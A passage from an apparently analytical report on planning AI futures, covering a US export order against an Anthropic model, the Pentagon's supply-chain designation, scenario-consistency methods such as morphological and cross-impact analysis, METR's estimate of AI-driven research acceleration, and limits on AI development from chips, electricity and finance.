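The order of 12 June was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The company could presumably have removed this constraint by building identity checks, given months to do so.

The two sides disagreed about whether the government had needed to act. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a dangerous jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. According to IAPP's *The global implications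 of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official said of the decision, "our hands were tied". But no law required the order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Officials often describe a choice as a constraint, so planners should check who could have decided otherwise.

The law did little to constrain the government. Trump's executive order on voluntary vetting said explicitly that it created no mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026), but that wording applied only to the vetting. The Commerce Department turned to export law. Rozenshtein thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced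 chips to China.

It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Foreign users of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's servers and never receive the model itself. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to this kind of remote use, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Trump's own officials also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list, in May 2025. Anthropic nevertheless obeyed. Papic's low ranking of law as a constraint fits the government's behavior here much better than the company's.

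Commercial pressure probably did more to shorten the ban. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long dispute could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for the restrictions to end. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it disappeared.

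An analyst who considered only the likely losses might have ruled out the order, but would have been right that it could not last long. As in Ukraine, the likely losses were a better guide to what followed the decision than to the decision itself.

Some limits outlasted the ban. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes that framework as voluntary in name only. A planner who considered only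 the nineteen days of the ban would underestimate how much the government had gained.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract in which the company barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen the wording, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American firm.

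Segal notes that the Pentagon did so while Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was supporting American military operations in Iran. The Pentagon evidently thought that it could cope with losing Claude, or that the principle was worth the loss. Someone reasoning from material constraints might have expected the Pentagon to compromise with a supplier it depended on.

The designation has lasted far longer than the June order. Rozenshtein called it legally dubious, but a federal appeals court upheld it in September by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, ruling that the government was punishing the company for its speech. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that the appeals ruling still stood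 in mid-November, eight months after the Pentagon made the designation.

The difference in duration is consistent with how many people each measure affected. The June order took a product away from customers around the world, many of them American, while the designation mainly hurts one company and those that want to use its models in defence work. Few people outside that group have a strong reason to press for its removal. A policy limit can last a long time if keeping it causes little trouble for the actor that imposed it.

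### Local votes against data centres

Voters can also limit the building of data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict it. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

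Papic's framework works well for data centres. Federal officials and technology companies may want more of them, but the median voter in a town can stop one. The vote is a policy limit for a company that has chosen a site there, but a costly limit for the company's national plans, because it can look for land elsewhere and offer the next town cheaper electricity or more tax revenue. The limit becomes harder to avoid if opposition spreads to most places with enough power and water.

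The measures were only a month old in early December, so nobody knows how long they will last. Voters can repeal them, and a state or federal government might try to override them. A planner could reasonably assume that most will survive until 2027, but would need a better reason to assume the same for 2035.

### Limits on five actors

The table lists the main political, legal and commercial constraints on five kinds of actor. Nearly all are costly limits or policy limits, so few would justify ruling out a future on their own. Planners can use them to decide whom to watch and to see what an actor would have to give up to get what it wants.

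| Actor | Political | Legal | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Voters oppose data centres near their homes; allies look for other suppliers after a cut-off. | Courts can strike down its orders, and it is unclear whether export law covers remote use of a model. | Long restrictions hurt American companies and help Chinese rivals. Private companies hold most of the expertise. |
| Beijing | It must keep a large middle class content. | Domestic law restrains the leadership little, but American export law restricts the chips that China can buy. | Growth depends on stable trade, and China has far less computing power than the United States. |
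| A middle power | Taxpayers may not want to fund a costly duplicate of American models. | American law can cut off models that its hospitals and companies use. | It lacks the capital and computing power to build a frontier model soon. |
| An AI company | It needs the goodwill of the White House and of towns where it wants data centres. | An export order can stop its sales within hours, and a supply-chain designation can cost it defence work. | It depends on investors and cloud providers, which may be the same firms, and loses customers when its models go offline. |
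| A chip maker | Governments use its products to put pressure on rivals, and local votes can delay its customers' data centres. | The Commerce Department can block sales to China by letter. | It relies on a few specialised firms, as Nvidia does on TSMC, and on heavy spending by AI companies. |

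## Consistency: removing combinations that cannot occur together

Planners can rule out more futures by looking at conditions in combination, because two conditions that are each possible may be impossible together. In 2028, an American company could be two years ahead of every rival, or a Chinese company could be six months behind the best American one, but not both. A scenario is consistent if all its conditions can hold at the same time.

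### Morphological analysis

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky founded morphological analysis, a systematic way to find and remove inconsistent combinations. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains the computer-aided version that he has used with government agencies and other clients. An analyst takes four steps:

1. List the variables that matter and the values each can take.
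2. Form every combination that has one value for each variable.
3. Take the values two at a time and judge whether each pair can coexist.
4. Delete every combination that contains an impossible pair.

Judging pairs of answers saves most of the work of inspecting every combination. N variables form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so nine yes-or-no questions form 36. Each pair of questions has four possible pairs of answers, so the analyst makes 144 judgements instead of inspecting 512 combinations. If the nine variables have four values each, the analyst makes 576 judgements instead of inspecting 262,144 combinations. Finding that two answers to yes-or-no questions cannot coexist rules out a quarter of all combinations.

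Some contradictions appear only when three conditions are combined. A scenario might have a middle power pay for its own frontier model, keep taxes the same, and keep its borrowing and other spending the same. Any two of these are possible together, but not all three, so an analyst who checks only pairs would miss the contradiction.

Ritchey reports that 1% to 10% of the combinations usually remain. Models of the distant future often keep many more, because analysts can confidently rule out so little that far ahead. He also warns against removing too many combinations. Beginners tend to look for a conflict between every two variables, even when the two are linked only through a third. For example, low investment might cause both high electricity prices and weak domestic AI models, but a country could easily have one without the other.

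### Three kinds of constraint

Zwicky, who worked by hand, recorded only whether a pair was possible. Ritchey also records why analysts excluded a pair, and distinguishes three kinds of constraint.

A *logical constraint* excludes combinations of conditions that contradict each other by definition. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters in the 1990s, one option was to build shelters only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone shelter of the same quality. These two options conflict regardless of any facts about bombs.

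An *empirical constraint* excludes conditions that cannot occur together, given what people know about the world. A study of disaster planning in Japan ruled out pairing earthquakes with a prevention strategy, because nobody can prevent an earthquake. Ritchey qualifies this with "yet", because such judgements depend on current technology. As with single conditions, planners can safely delete a combination only if a fixed limit prevents it.

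A *normative constraint* excludes conditions that people think should not occur together, on ethical or practical grounds. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that the country could give specialised equipment to nearly every rescue service, but that doing so without training the crews was bad policy. The group therefore excluded that combination, although such mismatches had caused problems in the past.

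That exclusion makes sense for an organisation designing its own future, since it can decide not to buy the equipment. It would be a mistake in a scenario about other people, who may well do something unwise. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, therefore asks analysts to use normative constraints with care and label them clearly, which lets readers distinguish the futures the analysts thought impossible from those they merely disliked.

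### From 512 combinations to 210

CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers. Its team began with 25 variables and kept nine that could change important decisions and were as causally independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question:

| Variable | What counts as yes |
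|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs. |
| Automated AI research and development (R&D) | AI agents could make the whole process of AI R&D at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it. |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. |
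| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately. |
| Narrow American lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. |
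| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI. |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. |

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four of its rules as examples. The counts in the next table come from applying these four rules in the order shown, and are not CFG's own.

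| Combination removed | CFG's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, with no multilateral agreement | These cannot all be true at the moment. | 448 |
| Escalating rivalry without automated AI R&D | Governments would probably not make AI so high a priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. | 336 |
| Neither scalable alignment nor automated AI R&D | Alignment is a less critical concern when AI is less capable. | 280 |
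| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more for policy. | 210 |

The rules divide the questions into separate groups, so multiplying the number of combinations left in each group gives the total. Five of the eight combinations of answers remain for the questions about automated R&D, alignment and rivalry. Seven of eight remain for those about the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement, and three of four for those about open-weight models and guardrails. No rule affects the question about useful agents, so both answers remain possible. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

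The first two rules remove impossible combinations, leaving 336. The other two remove a further 126 that CFG judged less relevant to policymakers. CFG then used its judgement to narrow the set further, merging combinations with similar storylines, until it had about ten main narratives. It revised these after consulting 20 outside experts.

Before those later cuts, 41% of the combinations survived, far above Ritchey's usual range. That is to be expected for scenarios that run into the 2030s. Most of the narrowing from 512 combinations to ten stories therefore came from judging which differences matter, rather than from showing that combinations were impossible.

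Such judgements depend on who is deciding. CFG says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse for reasons other than low likelihood. A health ministry choosing software for its hospitals might care about that future more than any other, since a model it could download and run safely would then be an excellent choice. If the ministry tested its options only against CFG's scenarios, open-weight models would look more dangerous than CFG believes they must be. Other organisations can reuse CFG's nine questions, but they should decide for themselves which combinations to leave out as irrelevant.

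### Problems with the rules

CFG's explanation of the open-weight rule conflicts with its notation. According to the explanation, CFG left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. The notation instead excludes worlds with powerful open-weight models and *inadequate* guardrails, where misuse is most likely. Both versions remove one combination in four, so the count is 210 either way, but the surviving worlds differ.

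CFG defines its guardrails variable as safeguards in closed models and biological design tools. These would not stop someone from misusing a model they had downloaded, so good guardrails and catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model could occur in the same world. To express the rule it describes, CFG would need a separate variable for whether large-scale misuse happens.

Taken literally, the alignment rule removes the situation CFG was writing in. In early 2025, AI could not triple the speed of research, and nobody had a reliable method for aligning systems too capable for people to check. The rule keeps the stranger world in which researchers have solved alignment but have not automated research. CFG presumably meant that alignment could be ignored where AI is weak. If so, it should have merged the two worlds.

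The front-runner rule has a more serious flaw. CFG defines the American lead as narrow when it is under a year, but its explanation of the rule describes a lead of at least a year. The explanation must contain a mistake, because under that wording an American developer two years ahead of everyone would satisfy both conditions. Under the original definition, the conditions contradict each other when the front-runner is American but not when it is Chinese, because an American developer that has fallen behind is also less than a year ahead. The rule therefore removes every world in which a Chinese developer leads by a year and no multilateral agreement exists.

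A Chinese lead may be unlikely in the next year or two, given China's shortage of compute. But China could reduce that shortage over several years, and CFG's scenarios extend to 2032. A European government would want to know how its plans would fare if the best models were Chinese. Ritchey recommends splitting a value that is too broad to show an important difference. CFG could have added "a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead" as a third answer to the question about the lead. This would have raised the number of starting combinations from 512 to 768, but the rule could then have removed the contradictory combinations without removing those with a Chinese lead.

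Outside reviewers can catch some unwarranted assumptions. CFG's team first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. Its outside experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote an ending for each.

### Whether an excluded future has already happened

The rule about rivalry excludes a world in which both governments escalate before AI can automate AI research, so it would be wrong if that had happened in 2025 or 2026.

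The best evidence about automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

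METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Even at 3, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 3^0.8 = 2.4, below CFG's threshold of 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

These figures do not settle whether AI had reached CFG's threshold, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR studied only one company. METR also measured how fast models were improving in practice, whereas CFG's threshold depends on what AI agents *could* do for the whole research process, even if nobody uses them. Still, AI had probably not reached the threshold by October 2026. It is even less likely to have reached it in 2025, since METR thinks other factors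 contributed more to the acceleration late that year.

It is harder to tell whether the rivalry had escalated in CFG's sense by late 2026. Both governments must have launched big projects to beat the other country to a decisive strategic advantage, such as investing more than $10 billion, nationalising companies or forming far-reaching partnerships with them. The US government's budget for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 is below the $10 billion threshold, but it leaves out military spending and partnerships with companies. Nobody can yet say, therefore, that the excluded future has happened.

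CFG's reason for excluding this combination is nevertheless weak. A government may start a huge project because it expects AI to automate research soon and wants to be ready first. Washington restricted China's supply of advanced chips for years while AI was contributing little to AI research. Export controls are a smaller step than a $10 billion project, but they show that a government can treat AI as a matter of national security long before AI reaches CFG's threshold.

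The answer also depends heavily on where CFG put that threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a similar threshold at twofold acceleration, and the company said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. If CFG had also chosen twofold acceleration, a planner might reasonably classify late 2026 as a world with automated research, and an escalation at that point would be consistent with the rule. Before deleting a combination, planners should check whether a small change in a definition would make it consistent.

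### Cross-impact balance analysis

Planners often know that one condition makes another more or less likely, without making it certain or impossible. Cross-impact balance analysis uses this knowledge. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 and published a full account in 2006. Researchers have used it mainly for energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the institute where he developed it.

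Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains the procedure. Experts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders each of the others, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The analyst picks a scenario and adds up the scores that each possible value of a variable receives from the scenario's other conditions. The scenario is consistent if, for every variable, no alternative value has a higher total than the one in the scenario. In symbols, a scenario with the value zⱼ for each variable j is consistent if

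Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every variable j and every alternative value l, where Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that variable i's current value gives to value l of variable j. A tie counts as consistent.

Suppose planners want to know whether AI progress will be fast or slow, whether the frontier gap will be wide or narrow, and whether Washington will restrict its allies' access to the best models or keep it open. The scores below are invented. Each row shows how a condition affects fast progress, a wide gap and restricted access. The scores for slow progress, a narrow gap and open access are the same with the sign reversed.

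| If this is true | Fast progress | Wide gap | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | −2 | −1 |
| Wide gap | +2 | | +2 |
| Narrow gap | −2 | | −2 |
| Restricted access | −1 | −1 | |
| Open access | +1 | +1 | |

The scores are based on the assumptions that fast progress makes it hard for followers to catch up and that a wide gap earns the leaders money for their next models. A wide gap also gives the US government something worth withholding, though restrictions cost American companies revenue and encourage allies to build alternatives.

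Now take the scenario with fast progress, a wide gap and open access:

- Fast progress receives +2 from the wide gap and +1 from open access. Its total is +3 and that of slow progress is −3, so fast progress passes.
- A wide gap receives +2 from fast progress and +1 from open access, so it also passes with +3.
- Restricted access receives +1 from fast progress and +2 from the wide gap. Its total is +3 and that of open access is −3, so open access fails.

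The scenario with fast progress, a wide gap and open access is inconsistent. If access is restricted instead, fast progress and a wide gap each total +1 and restricted access totals +3, so the scenario is consistent. The only other consistent scenario has slow progress, a narrow gap and open access. The remaining five combinations are inconsistent, but morphological analysis would have kept all eight because no two conditions in the example are impossible together.

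Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. In both, two of the five, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. An analyst who compared only Tom and Ray would have found no reason to remove the combinations in which their opinions differ.

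The method can eliminate many futures because of a few debatable scores. In the invented example, another expert might argue that a company far ahead of its rivals has the most foreign sales to lose, and so will press Washington hardest to keep access open. That expert would give a wide gap a score of −2 for restricted access and a narrow gap +2. Two scenarios would still survive, but different ones: fast progress with a wide gap and open access, and slow progress with a narrow gap and restricted access. An allied government planning its AI purchases would draw opposite conclusions from the two tables.

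One safeguard is to vary the scores and see which scenarios still pass. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, do this for Germany's energy transition, using 15 variables with three values each, or about 14 million combinations. They change the scores at random many times and report how often each scenario remains consistent. But a single language model produced the initial scores by playing all five experts on a panel. The simulated experts argue with one another but may make the same mistakes, and randomly varying a mistaken score will not necessarily correct it. Ross and Ross also caution that a scenario can pass the test without being fully coherent as a story.

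Another weakness is that the method favours futures that would last. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes its purpose as identifying "possible stable futures". In a consistent scenario, the conditions support one another and none is under pressure to change. An analyst who had correctly scored the commercial pressure against Washington's ban on Anthropic's models might have deleted the ban as inconsistent, even though a hospital that depended on the models would still have had to cope with it for nineteen days.

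### Generating the path as well as the outcome

Both methods produce a list of conditions, and planners must then invent a story that leads to them. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (October 2026) describe a program that also generates the story. It uses automated planning, a branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions.

The analyst first lists possible events, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The program starts from a known situation and searches for chains of events up to a fixed length. It rejects a chain if an actor does something that neither serves its aims nor responds to another actor, if an event is unconnected to the rest, or if two incompatible conditions hold at any point. It also rejects chains that do not affect the user's concerns or that end as the user already expected. If several chains lead to the same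 outcome, it returns one.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. An embargo requires a united cartel, so the program rejects any sequence in which the cartel splits while its embargo is in force. Of the fourteen possible sequences of up to three events, including one in which nothing happens, two remain. In one, a war leads to an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing country's economy grows.

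They then tested the program on wars among six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They gave it the situation on 1 January 2021, taken largely from news data, and a list of 65 types of event. Six countries form 15 pairs, and since each pair could be at war or at peace, there were 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. With chains of up to five events, the program returned eight. Five pairs were at war in at least one of these:

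| Pair | War by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes |
| Iran and Israel | Yes |
| Iran and the United States | Yes |
| Iran and Ukraine | No |
| Russia and the United States | No |

The program therefore identified all three wars that occurred among the 15 pairs and raised two false alarms. Picking five pairs at random would have had only a 2.2% chance of including all three wars.

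However, random guessing is too low a standard. The starting data already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that went to war, so listing those seven would have raised only four false alarms. The program improved on that list by leaving out two pairs, Russia–Israel and China–United States. Dropping two of the seven at random would have kept all three wars 29% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

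Abdelwahed and colleagues also designed the test after the wars had begun. They used data from before 2021 for the starting situation, but they already knew the outcome when they chose the countries and defined war, and their definition includes a two-day exchange of strikes. The scenarios' stories were also less accurate than their predicted outcomes. In the scenario for a war between Iran and the United States alone, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did.

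The limit on the number of events removes many possible futures. The program found five outcomes when it allowed up to four events, eight with up to five, nine with up to six and eleven with up to seven. All three wars were under way at once for a few days in June 2025, but that combination is not among the eleven. The program excluded it because reaching it takes more events than the limit allows, which is a poor reason to leave it out of a plan.

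A second test covered disruption on four shipping routes. The program returned three outcomes for each route, and four of the twelve occurred. Abdelwahed and colleagues discount one of these, the blocking of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set the model's thresholds. The program found the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, which would have taken more than five events. It correctly had ships avoiding the Panama Canal but sent them around South America, whereas the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama on a railway that was not in the model.

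The conflict test could draw on a standard catalogue of international events, but the shipping test had none, so its designers had to compile their own list from earlier research. Anyone applying the program to AI competition would also have to compile a list. If planners had written theirs in 2025 and left out an export order against a model that foreigners use remotely, the program could not have generated the events of June 2026.

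## Limits on AI development: chips, electricity, money and the ability to copy

Whether a scenario is consistent often depends on how much computing power someone can get. If China trains the world's best model in 2028, for example, its developers must have got the chips from somewhere. They also need electricity, money and skilled staff. Usually one of these four resources runs out first and stops growth. This is the *binding limit*, and until it eases, relaxing any other limit has no effect. A company with 100,000 chips and enough electricity for 400,000 cannot train a model faster by building another power station.

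### What one gigawatt can train

Training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of time in useful work × duration

The formula comes from *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the resources going into AI. The guide explains how to work out the figure when developers do not publish it. Epoch AI estimates that chips do useful work 30–50% of the time in most large training runs, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

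Take a data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW), about as much as the largest in operation. According to Nvidia, 100 megawatts (MW) can run 40,000 of its newest Rubin chips, so one gigawatt can run 400,000. Each performs up to 17.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the 8-bit format common in training. If the chips do useful work 40% of the time for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

400,000 × (17.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁸ calculations.

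This is 24 times the threshold of 10²⁷ that CFG used to define a powerful open-weight model. The result would be 1.8 × 10²⁸ at 30% useful work and 3.0 × 10²⁸ at 50%. It also depends on the age of the chips, because one gigawatt could run about 472,000 chips of Nvidia's previous generation, by the figures in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and together they would do a third as much training.

The next table shows what happens when the operator has fewer chips or less electricity.

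| Case | Chips owned | Electricity | Chips running | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data centre | 400,000 | 1 GW | 400,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the chips | 200,000 | 1 GW | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the chips, twice the electricity | 200,000 | 2 GW | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the electricity | 400,000 | 0.5 GW | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the electricity, twice the chips | 800,000 | 0.5 GW | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
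| Half of both | 200,000 | 0.5 GW | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

Chips are the binding limit in the second and third rows, and electricity is the binding limit in the fourth and fifth. Losing half of both is no worse than losing half of either. Real operators have a little more flexibility. They can train for 200 days instead of 100, and an operator short of electricity can run all its chips more slowly, which usually reduces performance less than switching half of them off.

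Which resource limits AI development depends on current supply as well as growth rates. A Stanford course page calls energy the current bottleneck and gives growth rates of 15% a year for energy and 45% for chip production. But if a country had ten times as much electricity as its chips could use, electricity would not hold it back for about ten years at those rates.

### Chips and memory

Epoch produces most of the public estimates of who has how much compute, so a flaw in its methods would affect many of them. It compares chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that would match their speed.

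Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei. These figures exclude other companies that design AI chips, such as Google and Amazon in the United States and Alibaba and Cambricon in China.

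Huawei's binding limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese manufacturers can supply enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

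Chinese memory production is growing fast, but by 2028 Huawei will face another limit, the computing speed of its chips per gigabyte of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Its advantage in total computing power would therefore only halve, from about 200 times to about 100 times. A planner who looked only at memory would expect Huawei to catch up much faster.

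Huawei's chips are slower mainly because export controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch doubts that Chinese versions of these machines will be ready before 2030 and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. Epoch's estimates for 2028 are uncertain, but even at the ends of its ranges most favorable to Huawei, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much compute. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

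China could get far more compute by importing chips, but its access to them depends on policy. The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. In January 2026 it began considering individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that a senior official pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped, but did not explain why or say whether they would resume. The same week, Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that Washington had tightened its rules to stop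 Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing for strict controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales have been much smaller, since $2.4 billion at an assumed price of $20,000 per chip is 120,000 chips, or 4% of three million. Still, the calculation shows that a change in American licensing could add more to China's supply of computing power over the next two years than Huawei is likely to.

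### Electricity

China has plenty of electricity for the chips it can get. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Japan, France and Britain, the middle powers in this comparison, would need a huge expansion of their power supplies to host an AI industry as large as America's. Each could host a single one-gigawatt data centre, which would take about 3% of Britain's power and less than 1% of Japan's.

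The United States has enough electricity overall but is slow to deliver more to new sites. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper by Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), reports that China has added an average of 50 GW of generating capacity a year since 2010 and the United States about 1 GW. China built a 1,287-mile power line from Sichuan to the east coast in under three years, while a 732-mile American line from Wyoming to the Southwest took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. Kalra and her colleagues chose well-documented Chinese projects, so the contrast may be larger than usual. They also note that China wastes some of its renewable power because it has too few lines to carry it.

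These delays have not yet stopped American data centres from growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW in November 2026. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site's true capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028, but such plans can slip. Work on that site's second phase paused in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Local votes against data centres could cause further delays.

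Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Over the same period, Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt. The two rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40% a year.

Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips. In November 2026 it had an estimated 170 MW of power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips. That was 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a 946 MW site in Tennessee. These figures imply that Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. China's ample electricity can make up for some of this inefficiency,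 but only if the country has enough chips.

Older projections need checking against these measurements. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a network of American data centres could supply 2 to 45 GW to a single training run by 2030, enough for between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ calculations. It also expected chip makers to have enough capacity for 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch has since begun to track individual sites through satellite images and building permits. It now thinks Nvidia alone could produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. One gigawatt of Rubin chips could do 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, the bottom of the 2024 range, in 100 days.

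### Money and skilled staff

Epoch estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has estimated up to $50 billion.

Anthropic has shown that a leading company can borrow such sums before it earns them. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion, with $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom and Google, which profit when more of these chips are used, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Lenders with Broadcom's protection and an earlier claim on repayment accepted 5.75% interest on most of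 the chip debt, while those with neither wanted 8.5%. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding limit on leading companies in the near term.

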